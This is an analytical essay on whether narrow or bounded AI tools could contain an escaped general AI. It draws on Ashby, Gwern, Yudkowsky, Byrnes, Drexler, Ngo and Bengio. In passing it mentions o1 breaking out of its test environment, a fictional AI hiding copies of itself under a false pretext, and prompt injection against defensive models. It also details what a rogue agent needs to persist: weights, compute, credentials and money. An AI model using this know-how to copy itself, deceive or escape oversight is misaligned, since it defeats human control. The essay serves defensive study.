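# Could narrow or bounded AI systems contain a general misaligned AI?

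## What would it mean for a narrow AI system to contain a general one?

A rogue AI acts outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. The most worrying kind is a general agent, which can plan and act over many steps in many domains, including ones nobody built it for. Suppose such an agent escapes onto computer networks and starts copying itself between machines. Defenders could send another general agent after it, as capable and as free to act as the first. Or they could use specialised tools, such as programs that patch software before the agent reaches it, detectors that spot its movement between machines, and controls that cut off its access to computers and money.

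If only an equally capable AI can stop a rogue one, defenders must build another system of the kind that has just failed, give it wide powers over other people's computers, and trust it when they have least reason to. If specialised tools are enough, defenders don't need such a system. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second reason why this matters. Older thought experiments about an "AI box" imagined confining the system inside the laboratory that made it. A defence that stops an AI when it tries to do harm in the outside world would work just as well against an AI that obeys a criminal or a hostile state, and against openly published models that no laboratory can recall.

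Officials may have to decide quickly how to respond to a rogue AI. In the exercise behind *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research institute RAND, participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) asks AI developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Whether a narrow system could provide such measures depends on what "narrow" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

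### Breadth, autonomy and limits

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, calls the specialised option "tool AI", meaning "narrow, rather than general, AI models for which agency has been removed or restricted". This is a reasonable working definition, but it combines two separate properties, being narrow and having little agency. "Restricted" agency is also ambiguous, since the system may decide very little for itself or may decide freely within set limits.

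Breadth is the range of tasks a system handles. A narrow system has one kind of task, whatever components it contains.

A system can be autonomous without being general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and puts it on a separate scale from generality. AlphaGo, one of the paper's examples, chooses its own moves in a game of Go but can do nothing else.

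A bounded system is one that people have deliberately limited from outside. They may restrict which files and machines it can touch, how long it can run, how much it can spend, or which actions it can choose from.

An AI system can be highly autonomous and tightly bounded at once, like a driverless taxi that may only use the mapped streets of one city. The industry's levels of driving automation, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes them, distinguish how bounded the car's environment is from how much a human must oversee it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats a software agent's autonomy as a design decision that can vary while its limits stay fixed. It describes five versions of an agent that have the same model, tools, ordinary desktop computer and research request, and differ only in how much the agent does without its user.

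Some researchers separate autonomy from generality less clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an influential 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises with generality, and it observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The older view is partly right, since it isn't useful to grant a system more independence than it has the skill to use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a sensible way to handle this. It grades what an agent can do on five levels, the upper ones resembling junior operators, senior operators and managers, and sets a maximum degree of autonomy for each level, though an organisation may always allow less.

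Five kinds of defensive system look like this on the three properties:

| System | Breadth of task | Autonomy | Typical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | Labels files as harmful or harmless | Runs unattended, plans nothing | Reads files, may quarantine them |
| Fuzzer | Looks for inputs that crash a program | Runs unattended for days, chooses only the next input | Works on a test copy of the software |
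| Cyber reasoning system built from general language models | Finds and repairs software flaws | High: plans, writes code and tests it without a person | A given body of code, a budget, a deadline |
| Incident-response assistant | Fairly broad: reads alerts and logs, explains them, suggests steps | Low: a person approves each action | Can read much, can change little |
| Open-ended defensive agent | Anything that might keep a network safe | High: sets its own sub-goals | Few |

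A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program random inputs until it breaks. A cyber reasoning system finds and repairs software flaws without human help, and in some contests also attacks. The American defence research agency DARPA has run two contests for these systems. The assistant in the fourth row has a broader scope than the cyber reasoning system in the third but far less autonomy, so a single scale from "narrow tool" to "general agent" would misplace one of them.

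The classifier seems the safest system in the table, but it can also do widespread damage. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus, which made customers' computers restart endlessly. The program had no goals or plans, but it had permission to remove files on many machines without asking anyone. Narrowness limits the kinds of mistake a system can make, but the amount of damage a mistake does depends mostly on the system's permissions.

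### A general model inside a narrow system

The cyber reasoning system and the assistant may well contain the same language model, which could also draft a contract or plan a holiday. The cyber reasoning system is narrow because of the ordinary software around the model, which passes it source code, lets it run certain tests, and accepts a proposed repair as output. With different software around it, the same model can become an open-ended agent.

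This splits the original question in two. In the strict version, the defence may not include any general model, so it must rely entirely on classifiers, fuzzers, firewalls, access rules and mathematical proofs of correctness. In the looser version, the defence may use general intelligence freely, provided that each system has one job and firm limits. A "yes" to the looser version is much easier to reach, but it is worth somewhat less because of where the safety comes from.

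A fuzzer is safe to leave running because it can't do much else. A language model inside a wrapper can, so its safety depends on the wrapper, which is software with flaws of its own. An intruder can also redirect the model by planting text in a log file or code comment that it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't work on a fuzzer. And if the defensive model comes from the same developer as the rogue AI, or had similar training, it might share whatever defect made that AI go rogue.

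Even so, the looser version falls well short of building an equal. It doesn't require letting the defending system move freely across networks, copy itself, acquire resources or pursue an aim for months. Those freedoms are most of what makes a rogue agent frightening, and they fall under autonomy and limits in the table. People still disagree about whether a defender can do without them. Vermeer's boldest example of tool AI is a "hunter/killer" program that would spread through networks and delete a rogue AI. It fits his own definition poorly, because he doubts that such a program could be both effective and under human control.

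### Four aims, from easiest to hardest

"Containing" a rogue AI can mean several things. Vermeer sorts his options by whether they would hinder its actions, stop or slow its spread, or eradicate it. He starts with an AI that has already escaped, so his list needs an earlier aim of keeping the AI out of a given system. The four aims below are ordered roughly by how much a defender must know about the AI.

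To keep an intruder out, a defender needs to know only the system under protection. The vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker in. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is the change to the software that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so that no patch exists. Patching a flaw closes it to every attacker, human or machine, clever or stupid, as far as that flaw goes. (The ranking holds for one well-run system. Keeping an intruder out of every computer on the internet is another matter, and nobody has managed it against human criminals.)

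The next aim is to slow lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from the first machine it controls to others on the same network. Defenders do this by dividing networks into segments and making sure that a password stolen on one machine doesn't work on another. They can set this up in advance, though it helps to know roughly where the intruder is. Success gains them hours or days, which may be all the time a response team needs.

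Disrupting the agent's work means preventing it from doing damage, or from coordinating its copies, while it is still running somewhere. To do this, the defender has to know where the agent is running, or at least what it depends on. For example, cutting the power to one data centre greatly disrupts an agent running there but has no effect if the agent has moved.

Eradication requires finding every copy, including idle ones on backup drives, because the agent may be able to start again from a single missed copy. This aim hardly makes sense if the developer has published the model openly, since thousands of people lawfully hold the same file. Defenders could at most shut down the copies that are running with harmful instructions or modifications.

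Containment here covers the first three aims, which are to keep a rogue AI from entering, spreading through or controlling systems. Vermeer also separates containment from eradication, writing that one method of shutting down the internet would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. He concludes that existing technical tools may offer no effective solution, but he is considering an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens the government's survival. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres. His conclusion therefore concerns the most extreme cases, and a rogue AI that escaped a test environment this morning and holds four rented servers would be much easier to contain.

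### What a rogue agent needs in order to keep running

Defenders can act against a rogue AI even though software has no body to capture. An agent built on a large language model needs considerable resources to run, and each is a point where defenders can intervene.

- It needs its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion of these numbers, and at two bytes each they fill about 810 gigabytes. The program that installed the WannaCry worm in 2017 was under 4 megabytes, some two hundred thousand times smaller. A file that large is slow to copy and hard to hide, so a data centre can cap how much data leaves the building and watch for big transfers. Compressed small models take up only about 4 gigabytes, but they are much less capable.
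- It needs computing power. Merely holding those 810 gigabytes in memory takes more than ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, before the model has produced a word. An agent could rent such chips, steal time on someone else's, or try to stitch together thousands of hijacked gaming computers, which would be slow and unreliable. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and investigate sudden jumps in use.
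- It needs network access, to reach its targets and to keep its copies in touch with one another. Since the full model is too bulky to plant on most victims' machines, the likely arrangement is a small program on the victim's machine that reports to a model running elsewhere. Blocking unexpected outgoing connections cuts that program off from the part that does the thinking.
- It needs credentials: passwords, access keys, the tokens that keep a user logged in. With a valid key an intruder may not need an exploit at all. Defenders can make keys expire quickly, demand a second proof of identity, and cancel everything after a suspected theft.
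- It probably needs money, to pay for computing power and services. Anyone, or anything, can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, but a bank account requires a legal person. Exchanges, payment firms and sellers of computing power can therefore refuse or freeze transactions.

These needs can partly substitute for one another, which weakens any single control. An agent can use stolen credentials in place of money, buy computing power with money, and use network access to get more credentials. It can even do without its own copy of the weights for a while by using a stolen key to run a model on the developer's servers, although the developer can end this by cancelling the key. But whenever the agent is doing anything, a copy of some capable model is in the memory of physical machines, drawing power in a building that somebody owns. An agent with enough stolen keys can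 make that building hard to identify and keep spare copies of the model in several others.

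## Why might defence need an equally general agent?

The case for a general defender begins with the attacker's ability to switch from one resource or method to another:

1. A general attacker can change its method, and can leave one domain for another.
2. A specialised defence covers only what its designers foresaw.
3. People are too slow to deal with whatever the specialised defence misses.
4. So the defender must itself be able to adapt, plan and act.

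The best support for this argument comes from four writers, but only one set out to discuss defence against rogue AIs, so some of the support is indirect. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a defender might adapt, plan and act within computer security alone, as AlphaGo does within Go, and be far less general than its opponent.

### Counting attacks and responses

The premise about foresight is similar to a mathematical idea in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to make the outcomes vary as little as possible, ideally getting the same good one whatever D does. Ashby uses "variety" to mean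 the number of different possibilities.

Ashby adds one condition, which is that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In his example D has nine moves and R has three. Any given outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can bring it about against at most three of D's nine moves. To have an answer to all nine, R must put up with at least 9 / 3 = 3 different outcomes. With r rows and c columns the minimum is r / c. If V stands for the logarithm of each number, the division becomes a subtraction:

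V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety, and its slogan is that only variety can destroy variety.

Suppose an intruder has nine methods of attack and the defending software has three automatic responses: isolate a machine, cancel a password, or block an outgoing connection. If each response defeats exactly one method, three methods fail and six succeed. If the intruder invents a tenth, seven succeed. Rearranging the software won't help, because a regulator R of fixed capacity has an absolute limit "no matter how R is re-arranged internally". On this reading, an attacker that keeps inventing methods will get past any fixed list of responses, and only a defender that can invent new responses will keep up.

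The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment can overturn it, as Ashby points out. But its condition can fail to describe a real network, where one response often defeats many methods. Isolating a machine works on the intruder inside it whether the intruder came in through a stolen password, a software flaw or a bribed employee. Ashby gives a second version of the law for such cases. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound drops:

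V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

With k = 3, the three responses could in principle deal with all nine methods, since 9 / (3 × 3) = 1.

People often quote the law without this correction, as the rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, rejects that version as untrue in general because it ignores buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which can only make its random movements more or less frequent and still copes with a complicated world of foods and poisons. (The example is encouraging only up to a point. A species of bacterium can afford to lose most of its members, and the poisons aren't trying to work out what its two moves are.)

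The law also doesn't require the responses to belong to one machine. Ashby allows R to consist of parts, and fifty narrow tools with one response each offer the same choice of responses as a single system with fifty. So the law concerns the breadth of the whole defence, which may consist entirely of narrow systems. Eric Drexler's reply to the case for general agents starts from a similar idea.

### Taking attack routes away

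Ashby counts only the disturbances that reach the system, so a method of attack that defenders have made useless no longer counts. He contrasts two extreme forms of protection. A tortoise's shell makes all sorts of bites and blows nearly harmless without the tortoise having to recognise them. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent, guess what is coming and parry it in time.

The argument for an equally general defender applies to defences that must respond to each attack as it happens. Patching a flaw, uninstalling an unused program and requiring a physical key at login block methods of attack in advance. If defenders remove six of the intruder's nine methods in this way, their three responses may be enough for the rest, without the defence becoming any cleverer.

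This weakens the premise about foresight but doesn't refute it. A programmer can remove a flaw without foreseeing how anyone would have exploited it, but she has to find it first, or choose a design in which flaws of that kind can't occur. Some variety also always gets through the defences of a useful network, because staff have to log in, email has to arrive and software has to accept updates.

Ashby also suggests that when a regulator seems outmatched, we check whether the disturbances vary as much as they appear to. He describes a water bath that must stay at a steady temperature. At any minute a draught may cool it, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put a cold object in it. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 400 such events, a number with 191 digits. Yet a simple machine with three correct responses can handle them all, because it has a response for each kind of event.

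An intruder's plan can likewise be original as a whole but consist of familiar steps, such as stealing a password, moving to another machine and sending data out. So a defender may not need to be able to think of every plan an agent could form, even if there are astronomically many. But a general agent may come up with a new kind of step, which never happens with the water bath, or do harm through steps that each look legitimate. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a fictional logistics AI, LogiCore-7, that hides extra copies of itself in other systems and claims this improves fault tolerance. A tool that judges one step at a time might not detect a problem.

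### An opponent that looks for the gap

Ashby's law treats the disturbances (D) as given, so it doesn't capture what happens when an attacker chooses them. A water bath that copes with 95 per cent of disturbances has the right temperature nearly all the time, but a network that copes with 95 per cent of attack methods may fail every time, because a capable intruder will look for the remaining 5 per cent and use only those. Ashby recognised that a contest between predator and prey, where each answers the other's last move, belongs to the theory of games.

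Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example from Go. Programs that learn only from records of human games can respond badly to a "ladder", a long forced chase across the board, because good players don't play out losing ladders and the records contain hardly any. Gwern calls such a system "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use". An attacker that knows what a detector was trained on can deliberately expose it to situations its training data doesn't cover.

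This is good evidence for the premise about foresight, at least where detectors learn from past attacks. But a Go program that explores for itself, or trains against opponents who try to make it fail, can learn to handle the strange positions in advance while still only playing Go. Defenders could train an intrusion detector the same way, against an inventive attacker on a test network, and it would become less brittle without becoming a general agent.

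An attacker that changes domain altogether is harder to prepare for. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states a "single domain theorem": if the attacker wins in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails, however strong it is elsewhere. This is true almost by definition, but it does rule out relying on network tools alone if a decisive attack could go through, say, biology. It doesn't follow that one AI must guard every domain, because laboratories, power companies and banks have their own defenders, who can use their own tools. A general defender could also lose in whichever domain most favours attack.

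The attack in the essay's own example also has several steps: an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. Every step has to succeed, so defenders need to stop only one. An agent that changes domain also needs new information and new contacts. If it gives up on a network it has studied for weeks and starts trying to win over laboratory staff, each approach is another chance for somebody to notice it.

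### Are people too slow?

Gwern makes the fullest case for removing humans from the process. He uses "tool AI" for a system that only supplies information and leaves every action to humans, while an "agent AI" acts on its own. He expects agents to outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons and partly because he thinks acting makes an AI more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step was taking. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. In security, the human share of the delay can be much larger. Suppose software spots an intruder in one minute and a duty officer takes thirty to approve disconnecting the machine. Instant detection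 would cut the response only from 31 minutes to 30, while letting the software disconnect the machine without approval would cut it to one minute.

People can also become a source of error. In advanced chess, where human-computer teams play each other, the human partner at first improved on the program's choices. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Someone who approves nearly everything also loses the ability to tell when to object.

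The volume of information is a problem as well as delay. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. The total is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete control. A security team watching thousands of machines has much the same problem. Institutions may do worse than individuals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) sees a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was dangerous.

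All this supports making defensive systems autonomous much more than it supports making them general, because most of Gwern's successful agents are narrow. A trading algorithm, YouTube's recommendation system and a chess program all make decisions without human approval, but none can do another's job. Antivirus software that quarantines files unattended also counts as an agent in his sense.

Gwern's argument about intelligence has the same limitation. He argues that an AI learns better if it can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. That seems right, but an AI can make choices of this kind, such as which log file to read next, without having any power over anyone else's computer. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, since it can always give advice instead of acting. The proof assumes that the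 agent has had enough experience to learn when to do nothing, which is a large assumption for a defensive agent. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern cites this as an example of what happens when competition has removed people from the process and nobody can step in quickly. A defensive agent that wrongly judged a hospital's network to be infected could do damage just as fast.

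The premise about slowness also fails to distinguish acting during an attack from planning for one. People may be too slow to approve each action during an attack and still have plenty of time to decide beforehand what should happen. For example, a rule that an engineer wrote months before an attack can disconnect a machine within milliseconds. Ashby makes the same point about the water bath, whose owner can either adjust the temperature all day or build a machine once to do it.

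Engineers can only write rules for attacks they foresee. Specialised tools can therefore handle familiar attacks at any speed, and people can handle new ones that are slow enough. The argument for a general defender depends on there being attacks that are both new and fast. An agent copying itself to a new base may not be very fast. Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, takes 108 minutes to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second, which gives a person time to intervene if they have been alerted. But deleting a company's files, or using stolen keys that already work, could take seconds.

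### Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act is enough

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) rejects the idea of relying on an AI that is safe because it is limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, starts from a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with an AGI, five others will be able to as well. A developer that builds only weak and safe systems does nothing to stop them.

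He concludes that somebody must use an AI for a "pivotal act", one that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He says that he doesn't actually recommend this and means it only to convey the size of the task. An AI that could do it would have to act across the world, in complicated surroundings and with dangerous technology, so it would be safe only if its makers had got its goals right. Hence there are no "pivotal weak acts": nothing is weak enough to be safe whatever the AI's goals and also strong enough to stop the next AGI. He backs this up with a dilemma. If the task were easy enough for a harmless AI, people could go and do it now. (A later edition from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, speaks of a "pivotal use" instead and keeps the reasoning.)

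Preventing all future rogue AIs is a much larger task than containing one, because somebody has to control what every capable developer does, indefinitely. To contain an agent running on four rented servers, defenders have to cut off those servers and cancel the agent's keys. That would not be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense, but it might be enough to deal with the immediate threat.

Yudkowsky's dilemma also leaves out quantity. People know how to find and repair software flaws, but there aren't enough skilled people to do it for every program in use. A tool that did this work ten thousand times over would let defenders repair far more software, and each repair could still be simple enough for a person to check. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that well-patched software doesn't stop the next developer from building an AGI, but that reply is again about prevention rather than defence.

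The two tasks become more alike if rogue AIs keep appearing. Suppose defenders contain each one with 99 per cent probability, independently of the rest. After 100 escapes, the chance that they have contained every one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a single failure is fatal, dealing with rogue AIs one by one only delays disaster, and defenders have reason to look for a way to stop further escapes. Defenders can learn from a failure that does serious but recoverable damage, which improves their odds against the next escape.

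Yudkowsky expects failures to be fatal because he has in mind an AI that could email DNA sequences to a laboratory and get its own microscopic factories. Network defences of any kind would probably come too late against such an AI. Whether his argument applies to containment therefore depends mostly on how capable the rogue AI is, and he gives no reason to think that the first AIs to escape will be that powerful.

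He separately objects to narrow AI itself, on the grounds that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because learning the first skill means learning the second. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to train a capable model that can only defend, since a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit them. It is less of a problem where a wrapper keeps the model to one job, though the wrapper may then have to withstand the model's own attempts to get around it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is a reason to distrust a general model inside a narrow system, but a fully general defender would give the model even more freedom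 to act.

### Would a good general agent win?

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios powerful AGIs on humanity's side would fail to stop bad ones, because attack has an advantage over defence, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough, the defenders would have limited resources, and some bad AGIs have to be prevented in the first place. Byrnes also doesn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

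That leaves him with extreme measures. Governments or others could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI. People could rely on friendly AGIs that are "non-corrigible", meaning their makers can't correct them or switch them off. Or the world could build an enormous defence system after a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

Much of Byrnes's post counts against a general defender, although his lack of faith in ordinary cybersecurity can make it look like support for one. If attacking is easier than defending, a defender that only equals the attacker loses. The defender has to be better, or somebody has to shift the balance in another way, for example by leaving fewer flaws to attack.

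Distrust limits a general agent more than other defences, such as a firewall, which needs far less trust. If people insist on approving each of the agent's actions, the thirty-minute delay returns, and the defender loses the speed that was the reason for building the agent.

The law adds to the imbalance in resources, because a defender has to answer to owners and courts while a rogue agent can run on stolen computers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares a defensive AI to several existing kinds of organisation. If it operated like a private security company, it might have few legal options outside its clients' servers. If it operated like a police force, it could act only within one country and only after somebody had broken a law. The law would therefore stop a general agent from using its greatest asset, the ability to go anywhere and try anything. The essay adds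 that defenders have legal funding, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. None of these depends on the defending AI being general, since a cloud company, for example, will act on a court order whatever software helped to prepare it.

By contrast, Byrnes's non-corrigible AGI would be both general and beyond human control. That would be the ideal defender if waiting for permission makes a defender too slow and an attacker could trick people into switching it off. Very few people would want to test this, because if the defender's goals were slightly wrong, the world would have two rogue AIs. Vermeer's doubt that a hunter/killer program could be both effective and under control applies even more strongly here.

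### What needs evidence

A general attacker can, by definition, change its method and domain. How quickly it does so and what traces it leaves are empirical questions about particular agents and networks.

The arithmetic behind the premise about foresight is sound, but its inputs can only come from observation: how many attack routes defenders can close in practice, how often one response defeats several methods, and whether capable AI attackers mostly recombine known kinds of steps or invent new ones. The premise is strongest for detectors that learn from past attacks and weakest for measures that remove a whole class of flaw.

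Whether human defenders are too slow is almost entirely an empirical question, and trading and chess are poor evidence about how people would defend a network under attack. The useful measurements would be how long an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to serious damage, and how long a prepared team or an automatic rule takes to cut the intruder off.

If those figures show that people can't respond in time, defenders will need systems that act without asking. They will need general systems only if many dangerous attacks are new as well as fast, and specialised systems fail against them even after training against inventive opponents. Justifying a general defender with few limits would take a further argument. Byrnes comes closest to making that argument, but expects that trying to create such a defender would be dangerous.

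## Why might specialised systems be enough?

Fifty narrow tools can offer as many responses as one general system if somebody builds all fifty. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler develops a picture of advanced AI around a similar idea. He objects to imagining a very capable AI as one mind with one goal. He observes that AI systems come out of research and development, and that people develop them to perform tasks. He calls a system that performs a task a service.

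A service does something that somebody wants, in limited time and with limited resources. Drexler's example, in a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, is a translation system. It translates better if it knows history, chemistry and human motives, so an excellent one might know more about the world than any person. But it only turns one string of characters into another. Drexler considers such a system superintelligent but not an agent. The same could be true of an intrusion detector, which might need to know a great deal about how people and companies normally behave to do its one job.

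No fixed list of services covers every task, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. If an intruder starts using an unfamiliar method, for example, a development service can train a detector for it. He calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services", where "comprehensive", like "general" in AGI, refers to the range of tasks covered. Some services would be agents, such as driverless cars, but each would have a limited job.

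Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, and the expert could keep solving them for a while without learning anything new. Developers can separate the two in software by training a detector in a laboratory and installing a copy that no longer learns. People can test a frozen copy more thoroughly than a system that keeps learning, although an attacker who obtains a copy can study it too.

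### A world prepared for hostile agents

Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share human values. His argument relies on the claim that very powerful services can exist before anyone builds such an agent. People can then use those services, without interference from such agents, to build defences strong enough to hold back any that appear later.

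The preparation would start with a design contest. AI services on a red team would invent attacks and others on a blue team would design defences, mostly in simulation. The organisers could tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favour, so that any surviving defence has a wide margin of safety. They could also give the defence far greater resources than the attackers have, because a civilisation preparing for its own survival could commit them. Defenders would then install the winning designs, with more than enough hardware, before any dangerous agent exists.

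After that, the defenders would need surveillance good enough to reliably establish an upper limit on what any untrusted party could physically do, and they would act early against threats that came near the limit. Crude measures might require harsh restrictions on everybody's resources, while better-designed ones could allow milder restrictions. Knowing the limit on a group's capabilities reduces how much defenders have to foresee. If they know that a suspect group has at most ten advanced chips, they know it can't run thousands of copies of a large model, and they don't have to guess what the copies would be for.

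Drexler also disputes that a superintelligent agent would have a hacking "superpower". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, meant an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower. An agent that could easily break into today's computers might have no superpower in a world where equally capable services had spent years repairing the software.

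Drexler's defence is made up of narrow systems, but it needs preparation in advance, services about as capable as the attacker at the tasks that matter, and greater resources. A firewall and a few malware classifiers meet none of these conditions. He claims that a strong defence doesn't have to be an agent, without claiming that a weak tool can beat a strong agent. He also expects the hostile agents to go on existing, so the defence would contain them rather than eradicate them.

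He prefers this to the common proposal of putting one AI with human values in charge of the world. He thinks that nobody could define those values in a way people would generally accept or build a system that everyone trusted with the job, and that powerful groups would attack any project that tried. But his own proposal also needs political agreement, since somebody has to run the surveillance and decide when to step in. He sets most of these questions aside and admits that his sketch raises more than it can explore. In the design contest, a red team searching for attacks on real software would build up a collection of working exploits that others might steal, a risk he doesn't dwell on.

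### How long would the head start be?

Readers of Drexler's report soon asked why there would be a period of unopposed preparation. He shows only that powerful services *can* arrive before powerful agents. Once one service can write long-term plans and another can carry them out, somebody might connect the two to the internet on the same day. Drexler replies that people would have little reason to do this, because an agent offers no compelling value beyond what services already provide. That may be true for a business, but a group that wants power has the most to gain from building an agent before the defences are ready.

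Drexler revisited his report after GPT-4's release and judged that its general picture had held up well, although language models were very different from anything he had foreseen. He had expected a separate system for each service, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thinks this partly supports his view, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a narrow role. But he concedes that general agents now look easier to develop than he had thought, and that people will probably build them even though services have made them less valuable.

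His review skips the section on security, so it doesn't address how this concession affects the head start. If the same model can serve as a translator one day and an agent the next, there may be hardly any head start.

But Drexler's conditions may be stricter than necessary. If the first hostile agents are weak enough to contain, defenders could keep repairing software and limiting access to chips while facing them, as they do now with human criminals. Their defences would have to improve at least as fast as the agents do. This is harder than preparing before hostile agents exist, but it doesn't depend on every ambitious group holding back.

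### Who coordinates the services?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepts that specialised services will probably replace people at most intellectual jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but doubts that these services will remain competitive with unified agents. His main objection is that powerful services are individually hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

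He gives his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide neatly. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. He thinks an AI could still have parts, but that requiring parts whose roles people can understand would greatly reduce its performance.

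A person or a system also has to combine the services when a new task comes up. Ngo imagines an "overseer" service that does this. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to follow complicated plans to the end. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. The system would then contain the general agent that the design was supposed to avoid.

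Companies might create such an overseer gradually. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI or the work of another, the company has little reason to keep them, and the remaining system may end up with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous but expects people to keep the important decisions, because strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for an AI to present several good options and let a person choose. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* is fairly sceptical of this, and Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools supports that scepticism.

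The objection is more serious for some network defence jobs than for others. Repairing software is easy to divide among tools, because one can look for a flaw, another can write a patch, and a third can test whether the program still works. Investigating a strange intrusion is harder to divide, like writing Ngo's essay. An odd login, a large file transfer and an unexpected bill from a cloud company may mean little separately, and somebody has to notice that they are connected.

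Rules written in advance can also do much of the coordinating, such as cancelling a password whenever the detector reports it stolen. If an incident still needs a planner, that can be a human team, or an AI that works on one network and loses its access afterwards.

Even with those limits, an AI planner would be the most dangerous part of the defence, because it could trigger everything the other services have permission to do. If one service can cancel passwords, another can isolate machines and a third can delete files, a planner that controls all three can do all of these things at once. The services would be safer if each checked its instructions. The password service, for example, could block any instruction to lock out more than 5 per cent of staff in an hour unless a person approved it. Drexler suggests building competition into such systems, with AIs checking and criticising one another's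 work. That helps less if the AIs are all copies of one model with the same blind spot.

### A predictor in place of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose removing agency from the most intelligent part of the system. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Ideally it would use every theory, weighted by how probable the data make it:

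P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

Suppose a company's AI agent tries to send 800 gigabytes to an outside server. The Scientist AI assigns a 90 per cent probability to the theory that this is a routine backup, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1 per cent. It assigns 10 per cent to the theory that the agent is copying its own weights, in which case the risk is 80 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 8 per cent. A system that kept only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent.

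Bengio and colleagues describe how the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. It first works out the plausible meanings of a safety rule, then estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

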